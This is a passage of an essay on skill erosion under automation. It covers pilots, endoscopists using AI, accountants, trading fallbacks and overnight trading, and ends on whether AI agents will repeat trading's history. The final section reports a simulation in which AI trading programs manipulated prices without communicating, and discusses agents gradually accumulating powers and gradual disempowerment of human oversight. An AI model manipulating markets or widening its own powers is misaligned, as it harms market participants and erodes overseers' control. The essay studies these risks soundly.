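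Bainbridge separated manual skills from the knowledge needed to work out what has gone wrong. People recall this knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they first acquire it by acting and seeing the result. She reasoned from earlier studies and took no new measurements.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested the distinction on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, although all 16 had trained in both.

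The 16 pilots still flew well by hand. While arriving at an airport with every aid off, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments and missed 15% of their speed targets, compared with 8% on autopilot. They did much worse at navigating without the computer. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing that followed without a significant error. Three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They could operate the beacon equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

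The researchers then made instruments fail, having secretly switched off the warnings that would normally report a fault:

| What the pilots did | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | Unreliable airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

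Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but noticing it didn't keep them out of danger. With the airspeed failure, 15 of the 16 pilots worked out what was wrong, and 15 still came close to a stall.

The study had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't prove that they had got worse. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults, and those who practised it at their airlines did no better than the rest. The test was also harder than a real flight, because the co-pilot had been told not to help. Every two minutes or so, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in these errors between pilots. People who keep following what the automation does may therefore keep their judgement. But there were only 16 pilots, and because the study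 didn't manipulate their attention, poor navigation could have caused the mind-wandering instead.

If traders are like pilots, they will remember how to type in an order by hand but are more likely to lose the habit of working out where the market stands and what to do next.

### Doctors with and without an AI assistant

Medicine has something closer to a before-and-after test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. During a trial, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors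 still did some examinations without it.

In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

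The timing was unlucky because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres with room to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and their patients may have differed. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the steepest drop, 12.1 points. Unusually good results over three months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

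The examinations done with AI raise a further doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved unaided a few months before. Earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight points, so something else may have lowered the rate for everyone that winter. The drop could also be due to chance once patients' age and sex are taken into account. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that the earlier trials may instead have exaggerated how much AI helps, if the doctors in them had also grown careless on the days without it.

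Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the drop but called it skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses. A doctor who can rely on the AI to spot growths may spend less effort watching every frame and more exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They thought this was dangerous only if hospitals failed to preserve the abilities needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The letter contains no data on whether the doctors did other things better, and a patient examined without AI still depends on the ability that declined. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating.

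A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked for direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it, and found only the Polish study. That June, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, reported a larger Norwegian trial with a different result. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The trial counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

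| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was detectably worse afterwards, though for the experienced doctors the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. The AI hadn't raised their detection rate, so they may not have relied on it much, which would have made them less likely to lose the skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues saw the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which unaided detection also held up.

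Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, and the second paper offers a way to reconcile them. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If the Polish drop was real, it may have been a lapse of attention that ends once people know they will no longer have help. That would also explain how doctors with decades of experience could decline within three months, which seems too fast for forgetting. Traders who use programs every day are in a similar position to the Polish doctors. They might recover quickly after a permanent return to manual trading, but in an emergency they would have to perform on the first day.

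### Losing a skill when nobody gets worse

A firm can lose a skill even if every person who has it stays sharp. Suppose a firm has 100 traders who can trade by hand, 10% of them leave each year, and it trains no replacements. The number left after t years is:

skilled traders = 100 × 0.9ᵗ

That leaves 59 people after five years and 35 after ten. If 20% leave each year, perhaps because the interesting work has gone, only 11 are left after ten years. Those who stay also lose skill through lack of practice. If each of the 35 could handle only 70% of their former workload, together they would do the work of about 24 people.

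The firm's headcount would stay the same despite the loss. If the firm fills every vacancy with someone who has only ever run programs, it still employs 100 traders after ten years, but 65 of them have never traded by hand.

Rebuilding takes longer the longer the firm waits, because fewer skilled traders are left to teach. If each one can train one newcomer a year and 10% of the skilled traders still leave annually, their number grows by a factor of 1.9 each year. Starting from 35, the firm is back above 100 in two years, but starting from five takes five years. If nobody is left, the firm has to find teachers elsewhere. This assumes that trainees have real trades to learn on, which a firm can't provide if programs do all the trading.

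Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the first automated plants depended on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines skill erosion at an accounting firm in northern Europe that gave up its software for handling fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm, which had nearly 1,000 employees. A company spreads the cost of a fixed asset over several years, but may spread it differently in its accounts and its tax return. For a machine that costs €100,000, it might deduct €10,000 a year in its accounts and a quarter of the remaining value each year in its tax return. After two years it has deducted €20,000 in the accounts and €43,750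 in the tax return, and somebody has to keep track of the difference for every asset.

From 2008 the software did the accountants' calculations almost without error. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they stopped checking them. One recalled copying the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax office. They could see how the software reached its results, but they rarely looked. In 2015 managers decided to replace it with a general system that couldn't do these calculations, without realising how much the accountants depended on it. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets and found that they no longer knew how to do the work. The one person whose job had been to keep everyone's knowledge up to date left soon afterwards.

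The firm had lost skills in more than one way. An accountant with long experience of fixed assets had become unsure how to account for them. Two others had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points. In an earlier version of the study, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) called the loss latent because it stayed hidden until the firm withdrew the software.

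This evidence comes from people's memories of a single firm, and nobody had tested the accountants beforehand. Some of their trouble must have come from the new system, since spreadsheets would have been slower for an expert too. But they relearned the work by doing it, checking figures by hand until the process made sense again. They still had the tax rules to learn from, and the work could be delayed while they learned.

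### Skilled, but out of touch with the market

Trading has changed more than accounting has, but some of a pit trader's skills, such as judging how much risk to hold, carried over to screen trading. This is presumably why many of LIFFE's locals could keep earning a living at it.

Even a trader with up-to-date skills needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Without that time, a person has to act on very little information. The FCA put the period of extreme dysfunction in sterling at 21 minutes, so a veteran called over from another desk might have understood the market just as it was returning to normal. Practice would not have helped, because the veteran had not been following the market for the previous half-hour.

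### Whether losing the skill means losing control

People sometimes argue that traders who can no longer trade by hand can't control the programs that replaced them. The argument needs three premises:

1. People who have stopped trading by hand can no longer do it well.
2. Controlling a program takes the same abilities as trading by hand.
3. Nothing else makes up for the missing abilities.

The first is plausible, but no one has measured it in trading. The evidence on pilots suggests that judgement declines more than handling, and the staffing example shows that a firm can lose the ability even if no individual does. The second and third depend on whether control means stopping a program, correcting it or replacing it.

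The second premise is mostly false for stopping a trading program. A person needs to notice that something is wrong, and the pilots did so in 47 of 48 cases with the warnings switched off, but they were flying the aircraft at the time. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Skill at manual trading doesn't solve that problem, but an automatic alarm or limit may, so the third premise fails as well. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Stopping a trading program is usually simpler than stopping an aircraft in flight, although the firm still has to deal with whatever the program has bought.

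Lost skill could weaken even this power. Bainbridge observed that part of the value of being skilled is knowing that one can take over if necessary. Someone who doesn't know how to do the work without the program may hesitate to switch it off. The accountants had good reason to keep trusting their software because they had forgotten how to do the job without it.

The inference holds for corrections that depend on knowing the market, but much less for those that depend on knowing the code. At Knight Capital the fault lay in old code, and veteran traders could not have found it. Nobody can check a fast program's decisions one by one, and Bainbridge argued that a human monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But that judgement may well come from having done the work. The accountants could no longer tell whether a report was right, and choosing a suitable algorithm for sterling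 at midnight takes a sense of how a thin market behaves. The pilots were also worse at diagnosing faults than at noticing them, and failed to diagnose 11 of the 48.

When people have to replace the program, the second premise is true by definition, because doing the program's work by hand is trading by hand. The third premise could still be false if the firm can get the skill from outside, for instance by sending its orders to a broker that still employs human traders. That works for one firm on an ordinary day, but if the same failure hits many firms at once, they will all be calling the same few brokers. For continuous quoting in a busy market, lack of practice and staff turnover make little difference, because people are too slow to do it anyway.

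## What it takes to keep a human fallback

A fallback is whatever keeps a function going when the machine that normally does the work fails or someone stops it. A human fallback needs enough people, and those people must be in practice, have usable tools and have enough time to act. Missing any one of these is enough to lose it, as some of the earlier cases show:

- People: in the 2010 flash crash, market makers who switched to trading by hand could cover only some of their usual securities.
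- Practice: the accountants who lost their software still had spreadsheets and time, but had forgotten how to do the calculations.
- Tools: people on the NYSE floor could not set opening prices by hand in January 2023, because the computer had already skipped the auction.
- Time: the worst of sterling's fall in 2016 was over in 21 minutes.

A rough formula shows why a surplus of one can't always make up for a lack of another:

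orders handled = n × r × (T − s)

Here n is the number of people, r is how many orders each can handle per minute, T is how many minutes pass before the damage becomes serious, and s is how many minutes people need to take over. Suppose ten traders need 20 minutes to take over in a 30-minute emergency and can then handle two orders a minute each. They can handle 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 orders. If lack of practice slows them to one order every two minutes and they need 25 minutes to take over, they can handle only 25. Hiring more traders doesn't help if their tools don't work, because r is zero, or if taking over uses up all 30 minutes, because T − s is zero.

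### What markets fall back on

On MIAX's options floor in Miami, electronic trading is the backup for human floor traders. Under a rule that MIAX Sapphire (2025) filed with the SEC, trading continues electronically if the floor becomes unusable. Open outcry stops unless the exchange chooses to open a "virtual trading floor", which is an audio and video call with its own pit.

Like the physical floor, the virtual floor would need working computers, because brokers would record each order electronically and the exchange's computer would execute every trade. The exchange could require market makers to type their bids and offers in a chat that the whole pit can see. A market maker whose connection dropped would be bound by a quote only if they had already agreed to the trade aloud. The virtual floor could therefore replace the building, but it would not help if the exchange's own system failed.

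Exchanges in New York and Chicago also fell back on machines when their trading floors closed in March 2020. Falling back from people to machines is easier than the reverse, because the machines are already running and can take on more orders at little extra cost.

When a trading system fails, the usual fallback is a halt, a backup system or another venue. On 8 July 2015 a technical fault stopped trading on the NYSE for about three and a half hours, but its listed stocks kept trading on other exchanges. On 1 October 2020 a piece of hardware failed at the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the switch to the backup didn't work. The exchange, which had closed its trading floor in 1999, stayed shut all day.

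The SEC's Regulation SCI, which covers the computer systems of exchanges and clearing houses, requires US exchanges to test their disaster recovery with selected members at least once a year. But these tests mainly cover switching from one computer system to another.

### Volumes then and now

In 1968 about 13 million shares a day were enough to overwhelm the back offices of the NYSE's member firms. The exchange closed on Wednesdays for the second half of that year so that they could catch up on the paperwork. Today's volumes are on a different scale:

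| Market | Shares per day |
|---|---|
| NYSE, 1968 | 13 million |
| NYSE, 1985 | 109 million |
| US overnight trading, August 2026 | 145 million |
| All US share trading, April 2026 | 17.8 billion |

The April figure comes from MEMX's *After-Hours Trading Trends; New Non-Penny Options Market Share Record* (2026). Virtu's *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026) puts the previous month higher, at 20.5 billion. The overnight figure is an SEC staff estimate reported in Randall's *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets* (2026). Overnight trading is less than 1% of US volume, but it exceeds what the NYSE handled in a day in 1985.

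April's total was about 163 times the NYSE's 1985 volume. The floor once had about 2,000 brokers, so at the same rate of work it would take about 326,000 brokers to handle today's trading. The comparison is crude, since the recent figure covers every US market and a broker with a screen can handle more orders than one on foot. But computers were already carrying small orders to the specialists in 1985, and programs now split large orders into many small ones, so the number of decisions has probably grown faster than the number of shares.

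No large market seems able to run by hand at its present volume. People could keep some small but important parts going, mostly the ones they already run. Dealers from eight firms set the London Metal Exchange's Official Prices in its ring every day, but they could not take over the exchange's 810,000 lots a day. *A day in the life of an options trader at Citadel Securities* (Toulon, 2026) profiles a trader who quotes prices to clients for very large index-options trades. She had joined the firm three years earlier, straight from university, so it is still training people for this work.

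### Ways of keeping people in practice

Real work is the most reliable practice, but a firm that has automated the work has to create a reason for people to do it. Exchanges, regulators and employers have several ways to do so, and some of them don't require a person at all:

| Method | Example | Does a person practise? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to quote | New York's designated market makers | Hardly, since programs do the quoting | Market makers' capital |
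| Duty to attend | The London ring's Official Price session | Yes, daily | Up to $1 million a year per firm |
| Paid privilege | New York brokers' late closing orders | Yes, daily | Higher fees for clients, later information for others |
| Rebate | Nasdaq's payments for good quotes | No | Exchange revenue |
| Mock session | MIAX's virtual floor | Yes, briefly | Staff time |
| Rotation | Pilots flying by hand | Yes, regularly | Slower or less accurate work |
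| Rehearsed shutdown | Disaster-recovery tests | Only if people take over | Staff time, and the risk of causing a failure |

A rebate for providing liquidity can easily become a payment for programs. To earn one of Nasdaq's rebates, a firm must, among other things, quote at the best price in the market at least half the time in an average of 1,200 stocks a day, which nobody could do by hand. The LME's compulsory ring session puts the duty on people instead. The LME's temporary fee discount applied to electronic trades, so it helped pay for the dealers but gave them no practice.

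Mock sessions are cheaper. Before its floor opened, MIAX (2024) scheduled practice sessions on the virtual disaster-recovery floor for spring 2025 and two industry tests on Saturdays in June. Such sessions show whether people can log in and follow the procedure, but they test judgement poorly because nobody loses money on a bad price.

Rotation would give traders more realistic practice at a higher cost. Suppose each trader on a desk of 20 works by hand one day in ten. That uses the equivalent of two traders' time. If the desk trades $50 million a day by hand, at prices two basis points worse than the program's, it also loses $10,000 a day, or about $2.5 million over 250 trading days. Nobody seems to have tested whether rotation keeps traders' skills up.

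In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, after its analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. Three years later the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, which makes it hard to judge whether the advice worked.

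There is some evidence that practice helps with handling. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots' manual flying was related to how much they had flown recently. The study did not assign anyone to practise, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the relationship. The evidence on judgement is less encouraging. Practice at diagnosing faults made no visible difference to the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator, though they may have practised with faults they knew were coming.

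The best argument for drills in finance comes from a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and has to honour a trade if one side fails. When Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, LCH.Clearnet in London became responsible for the bank's side of 66,390 interest-rate swaps with a face value of $9 trillion. It followed a procedure it had rehearsed with its members and brought in traders whom other banks had agreed in advance to lend. They offset the main risks and had auctioned the portfolio in parts by 3 October. LCH.Clearnet said Lehman's collateral more than covered the cost.

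That fallback met all four conditions. But the traders dealt in swaps for a living and had nearly three weeks, so the case can't show how much the drills contributed.

Rehearsals can also cause the failures they are meant to prevent, as Knight Capital's weekend exercise did in 2011. A firm that rehearses a shutdown needs someone to confirm afterwards that everything is back to normal.

### The night shift

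American exchanges began trading shares overnight at 9 pm New York time on Sunday 6 December 2026. Five exchange groups took part, according to Randall, and trading now runs until 8 pm on Friday with an hour's pause each evening. Private markets called alternative trading systems had offered overnight trading for years, so the change is partly in where that trading happens. It also extends the hours in which a firm might need a human fallback.

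Covering one seat for 23 hours a day, five days a week, takes 115 hours a week. That requires nearly three people working 40 hours each, and more than three with holidays and sick leave. A firm that wants two people present at all times, so that one can check the other's corrections, needs six or seven. One person can cover the regular session from 9:30 am to 4 pm, which takes only 32.5 hours a week.

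Many firms have decided not to do this yet, or don't know how. Citi's head of North American market structure told Reuters that the bank did not plan to join on the first night, and called institutional demand "tepid" (AsiaOne, *Round-the-clock trading looms, bringing headaches and opportunities*, 2026). A survey found "substantial uncertainty" about how to cover the extra sessions (Traders Magazine, *40% of Firms Aim to Offer Near 23-Hour Trading by Year-End*, 2026). Executives at the banks BNY and State Street expected high costs for the industry (Natale, *Bankers question value of round-the-clock trading*, 2026). In a survey of institutional traders, only 14% supported round-the-clock trading, and 29% worried about fatigue and burnout (InvestmentNews, *Buy-side traders raise concerns over risks tied to 24/7 equity trading*, 2026).

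AsiaOne reports that market makers in Asia advertised jobs as the launch approached. Staff there can cover the New York night during their own day, an arrangement known as "follow the sun". *Preparing Hedge Funds for 23/5 Trading* (Corwell and Zarouni, 2026) suggests either this or on-call rotas for small funds that can't afford a large increase in staff. Corwell and Zarouni work for Kroll, a consultancy that sells help with the transition. They expect that someone will be watching, "at least periodically", when a fund's traders are active at 2 am.

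Each arrangement puts a different condition at risk. Someone on call may be experienced, but has to wake up, log in and find out what is happening. If that takes 15 minutes and the firm is losing money as fast as Knight did, the delay costs $150 million. Staff in Singapore are awake but may have handled few American shares in busy conditions, much as staff in Asia had little experience of sterling in 2016. KPMG's *24x5 trading* (2025) predicts that regulators will want staff with the necessary skills in every hour of trading, which is harder than having someone on duty.

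The people most active at night may not work for trading firms. SIFMA's *Building the Roadmap to 24/7 Trading* (2026) summarises an industry meeting where panellists discussed data from before the exchanges joined overnight trading. In that data, retail investors supplied about 40% of the liquidity on some alternative trading systems. Within ten seconds of a trade, prices had typically moved against them by more than they earned from the spread. So people have returned to supplying liquidity in thin markets, but they have no duty to stay and, on these figures, have good reason to leave when trading becomes volatile.

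The nightly gap in which firms maintain systems and fix errors has also shrunk from eight hours to one, which SIFMA reports that panellists saw as a significant constraint on recovery. A team that found a fault at 8 pm used to have until 4 am to deal with it, but now has until 9 pm unless the firm skips overnight trading. NYSE Arca, one of the exchanges open overnight, planned to let firms block overnight trades entirely, but prices can still move against a firm's holdings while it isn't trading.

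Nasdaq runs a separate copy of its trading system overnight, with fewer order types, under rules the SEC approved in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). The overnight system accepts only limit orders and rejects any priced more than 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater, from the current best quote. If the best offer is $40, the system rejects a bid above $44. This stops a single wildly mispriced order, but the permitted range moves with the quotes, so it would not stop a steady fall in prices.

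The price bands that pause trading in a single stock apply only from 9:30 am to 4 pm, and the panellists had not agreed on what should replace them overnight. Corwell and Zarouni point out that a trader who asks Nasdaq after 8 pm to cancel an obviously mistaken trade has to wait until the next business day. People can therefore correct less at night, when spreads on S&P 500 stocks are about three times as wide as during the day.

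Andrew McCormick of Chainlink Labs, which sells blockchain technology to financial firms, proposes using AI tools to help monitor overnight trading, with human oversight and a way to escalate problems (McCormick (2026), in *Wall Street is moving to 23/5 trading. Crypto proved it works*). That could reduce the number of people who have to watch screens, but someone would still have to be awake to receive escalated problems.

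### Halts and simpler machines, or people

A firm could reasonably decide not to keep people ready to take over from its programs. Halting trading doesn't depend on anyone's skill, and standby staff are expensive when they're rarely needed. If a team costs $1 million a year and the firm has a 5% chance of needing it in any year, the team has to save $20 million each time it's needed to pay for itself. The same money might buy better automatic limits or a second, separately written program that can only cancel orders and reduce positions. Such a simple program has fewer ways to go wrong, and the firm can test it every day.

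This argument is convincing for continuous quoting in busy shares, where people are too slow anyway. Not trading overnight is also sensible for a fund that has no need to.

But a halt stops new trades without removing existing obligations. Some functions have to continue, or resume by a deadline:

- Getting out of a position: after Knight's program stopped, the firm sold most of its unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount.
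- Collecting collateral: a clearing house that stops asking for payments becomes more exposed as prices move.
- Handling a failed member: LCH.Clearnet could not leave Lehman's swaps alone until markets calmed down, because their value changed every day.
- Setting a price that contracts depend on: a cable maker and its supplier still need a copper price on the day their contract specifies.
- Restarting: someone has to decide that the fault is gone and that trading can resume.

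Machines already do some of this work. The LME produced its Official Prices electronically for seventeen months, and automatic auctions restart most halted stocks. A human fallback is most valuable where there are few decisions, each involves a lot of money, and people have hours or days to make them. It is also easiest to keep there, because a small group can handle the decisions and a drill can resemble the real event.

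Even a firm that relies entirely on halts needs staff on duty who can find the fault while trading is stopped. In the first months of overnight trading, whether they have such staff is a more pressing question for most firms than whether their staff could trade by hand. Respondents to a survey by DTCC, which clears and settles US share trades, asked for stronger controls and staffing in DTCC's own overnight operations.

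## How far the trading record applies to AI systems

Trading programs took over decisions that someone could reduce to rules and numbers. AI agents can take on looser work. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment system. Someone who expects agents to repeat the history of trading could argue as follows:

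1. Competition rewards organisations that delegate decisions sooner.
2. Each organisation that delegates makes it more likely that others will.
3. People and organisations lose abilities they don't use.
4. So the period in which they could still reverse the delegation is short and easy to miss.

Trading firms are already deciding how much to leave to agents, so their choices are the most direct evidence available.

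### What AI agents may decide in trading in late 2026

Most British financial firms use AI, but very few let it act freely. The latest survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, found that 86% of firms use AI, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). The survey's 2024 edition gave 75% for 2024 and 58% for 2022. In log-odds, the share has risen by about 0.03 a month since 2022, close to the pace at which Chicago's pits lost futures trading after 2004. But the share counts firms that use any AI at all, so it is weak evidence of who makes the decisions.

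According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, 80% of the firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year. The answers were self-reported, and only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater forbid AI to decide trades on its own. Large firms like these have used conventional trading programs for years, so the ban presumably covers newer systems that would choose what to trade.

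Another survey seems to contradict this one. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in Britain. The samples differ, and the meaning of "autonomy" probably does too, since it can cover anything from sending a reminder unprompted to moving money. The meaning of the "automated share" of trading also varies.

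AI agents have advanced furthest in preparing decisions. Man Group, a London investment manager, confirmed in 2025 that it had deployed AlphaGPT, which generates trading ideas, codes them and tests them on past data, according to the CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026). The people who chose strategies used to do this work. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the capital-markets firms surveyed regularly used generative AI. These uses of AI resemble electronic trading before it became algorithmic, when machines did much of the work but a person still made the decision.

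*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to keep that choice for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto analytics company Nansen, expects people to trade mainly through agents by 2028. Both forecasts come from people with a stake in the outcome. Like the traders, LIFFE had a plausible reason in May 1998 to think its interest-rate contracts needed a trading pit, but those contracts had left the pit by the end of 1999.

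Today's AI agents are too slow to replace the programs that quote prices. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) measured more than four minutes per decision for TradingAgents, an academic system built on language models. That is still fast enough to choose a strategy or value an unusual bond. People kept or regained roles in trading mostly where there was time to think, and agents aren't too slow for those roles.

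### What the authorities have published

Members of Parliament accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). The Bank was running simulations and working with other countries' authorities to study how AI agents might affect trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests would focus on herding, in which many programs buy or sell the same thing at once.

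Agents can herd or manipulate prices without conspiring. In a simulation at the Wharton School, AI programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to one another's trades.

Breeden later told a central bankers' conference in Sintra, Portugal, that firms probably couldn't count on having "a human in the loop" for everything an agent does, Computer Weekly reports. A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before it happens. The Bank was also researching kill switches, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026).

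*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) suggests that supervisors may require human approval for high-impact decisions, and considers it unlikely that most countries will soon let AI systems take full charge of decisions made on clients' behalf. This is compatible with Breeden's view if people approve a few large decisions and leave the small ones to agents. A fund manager who picks the shares and lets a VWAP program buy them already works this way. The FCA's *The Mills Review* expects financial services in general to move from occasional, human-led activity to "continuous and delegated" activity.

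### Whether competition rewards delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that competition will push people out. It predicts that companies insisting on strict human oversight will fall behind those that give AI systems substantial control, perhaps too far to survive.

The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing to try out AI agents with retail customers. An FCA official told Reuters that the new risks came mainly from how quickly agents can act.

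But the 80% and 2% figures suggest that competition has so far rewarded firms more for using agents than for leaving them unsupervised. A firm whose program goes wrong may lose money at once, as Knight Capital did. Being early didn't guarantee success in trading either, since Frankfurt's electronic Bund market was thinly traded for years despite its lower costs.

Firms are more likely to gain a competitive advantage by delegating decisions to AI where errors do little harm or where the harm falls on someone else. If an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer loses the money and may never find out why. The insurer saves on wages but bears only part of the damage, so its competitors have a reason to copy it even if customers as a whole are worse off.

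### Whether each switch leads to others

This premise is weaker for AI than for trading because a trader needs other traders nearby, while an accountant can use an agent whether or not other accountants do.

The two-venue model used earlier for trading floors shows what difference this makes. In that model, b is the value of being where everyone else is and d is the machine's extra advantage. Suppose that switching to the machine costs the equivalent of 1 and going back costs 6:

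| | Everyone switches when d exceeds | Everyone goes back when d falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Trading floor (b = 10) | 11 | −16 |
| Work with little need for company (b = 1) | 2 | −7 |

When b is small, an organisation has less reason to wait for others, so it starts delegating while the machine's advantage is still small. It also needs less persuading to return to human decisions, and the main remaining obstacle is the cost of hiring and retraining people. Agents could therefore spread without the decades of waiting that trading floors went through, and each organisation could reverse the change on its own.

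Even so, b is unlikely to be zero. If a manufacturer's suppliers all use agents that answer within seconds at any hour, a purchasing department that replies the next morning will miss some offers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar network effect in culture, where people who avoid AI could find it harder to take part in public discussion once others communicate through it.

Organisations also share suppliers. In the British survey, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. When one of these suppliers improves an agent, many customers get a reason to delegate more at the same time.

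### Whether unused abilities decay, and how long the way back stays open

The evidence from pilots, doctors and accountants applies to AI about as well as it does to trading, with the same gaps. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss of skill may begin before any machine takes over. If a firm expects to automate a task, it has little reason to train people for it, and students have little reason to learn it. The shortage of skilled people then becomes a reason to automate. They predict this effect, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, but don't measure it.

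In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, a July 2026 essay, Spinellis thinks much of the resistance to AI agents is a moral panic and compares agents to subordinates and outside contractors. Managers have always delegated, and a company can outsource work sensibly if it keeps enough expertise to specify the work, judge the result and replace the supplier. Boeing gave away too much of that expertise on the 787, which was nearly three years late. But Spinellis also sees a difference, because a junior employee gradually learns the business and may one day run part of it, whereas an agent normally doesn't develop this way.

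Only 24% of the firms in the British survey said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. By Spinellis's standard, many of these firms would struggle to judge the work. The figures don't show that the firms' knowledge has decayed, though, because they may never have had it.

Every return to human trading depended on people who were still employed in related work, and general agents could also take over that work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, while AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work. If an agent takes over claims handling and related jobs within the same few years, an insurer that wants human claims handlers again will find few people with recent experience.

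The trading record supports "easy to miss" better than "short". There was almost no warning in LIFFE's spreads that trading in Bund futures was leaving the exchange. But Chicago's pits closed eleven years after they lost the majority of trading, and the London ring reopened after being closed for more than a year.

AI agents may have no measure as visible as market share. The Substack writer meelod describes in *Useful Is Not Governable* how assistants slowly gain powers, as one person connects a database and another automates the last click because it seemed a nuisance. The CFA Institute calls this "governance drift" in finance and gives the example of firms that widen a limit to reduce overrides and never tighten it again. Citigroup did much the same when it raised a threshold in March 2020 and left it there for two years.

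### Where agents resemble trading programs

Trading programs and AI agents are most alike in how people can supervise them. People can't approve each order from a fast program or read every step taken by an agent that handles thousands of security alerts, so they have to set limits beforehand and judge the results afterwards. An agent's choices can also look reasonable individually, as the trades from Two Sigma's altered models did.

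The differences work in both directions:

| | Trading programs | General AI agents | Effect on people's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Profit and price, visible at once | Often slow or disputed | Errors are harder to notice |
| Task | Buying and selling within set limits | Writing code, sending messages, spending money | Limits are harder to define |
| Stopping everyone | An exchange can halt its whole market | No single body can halt every agent | A collective stop is harder |
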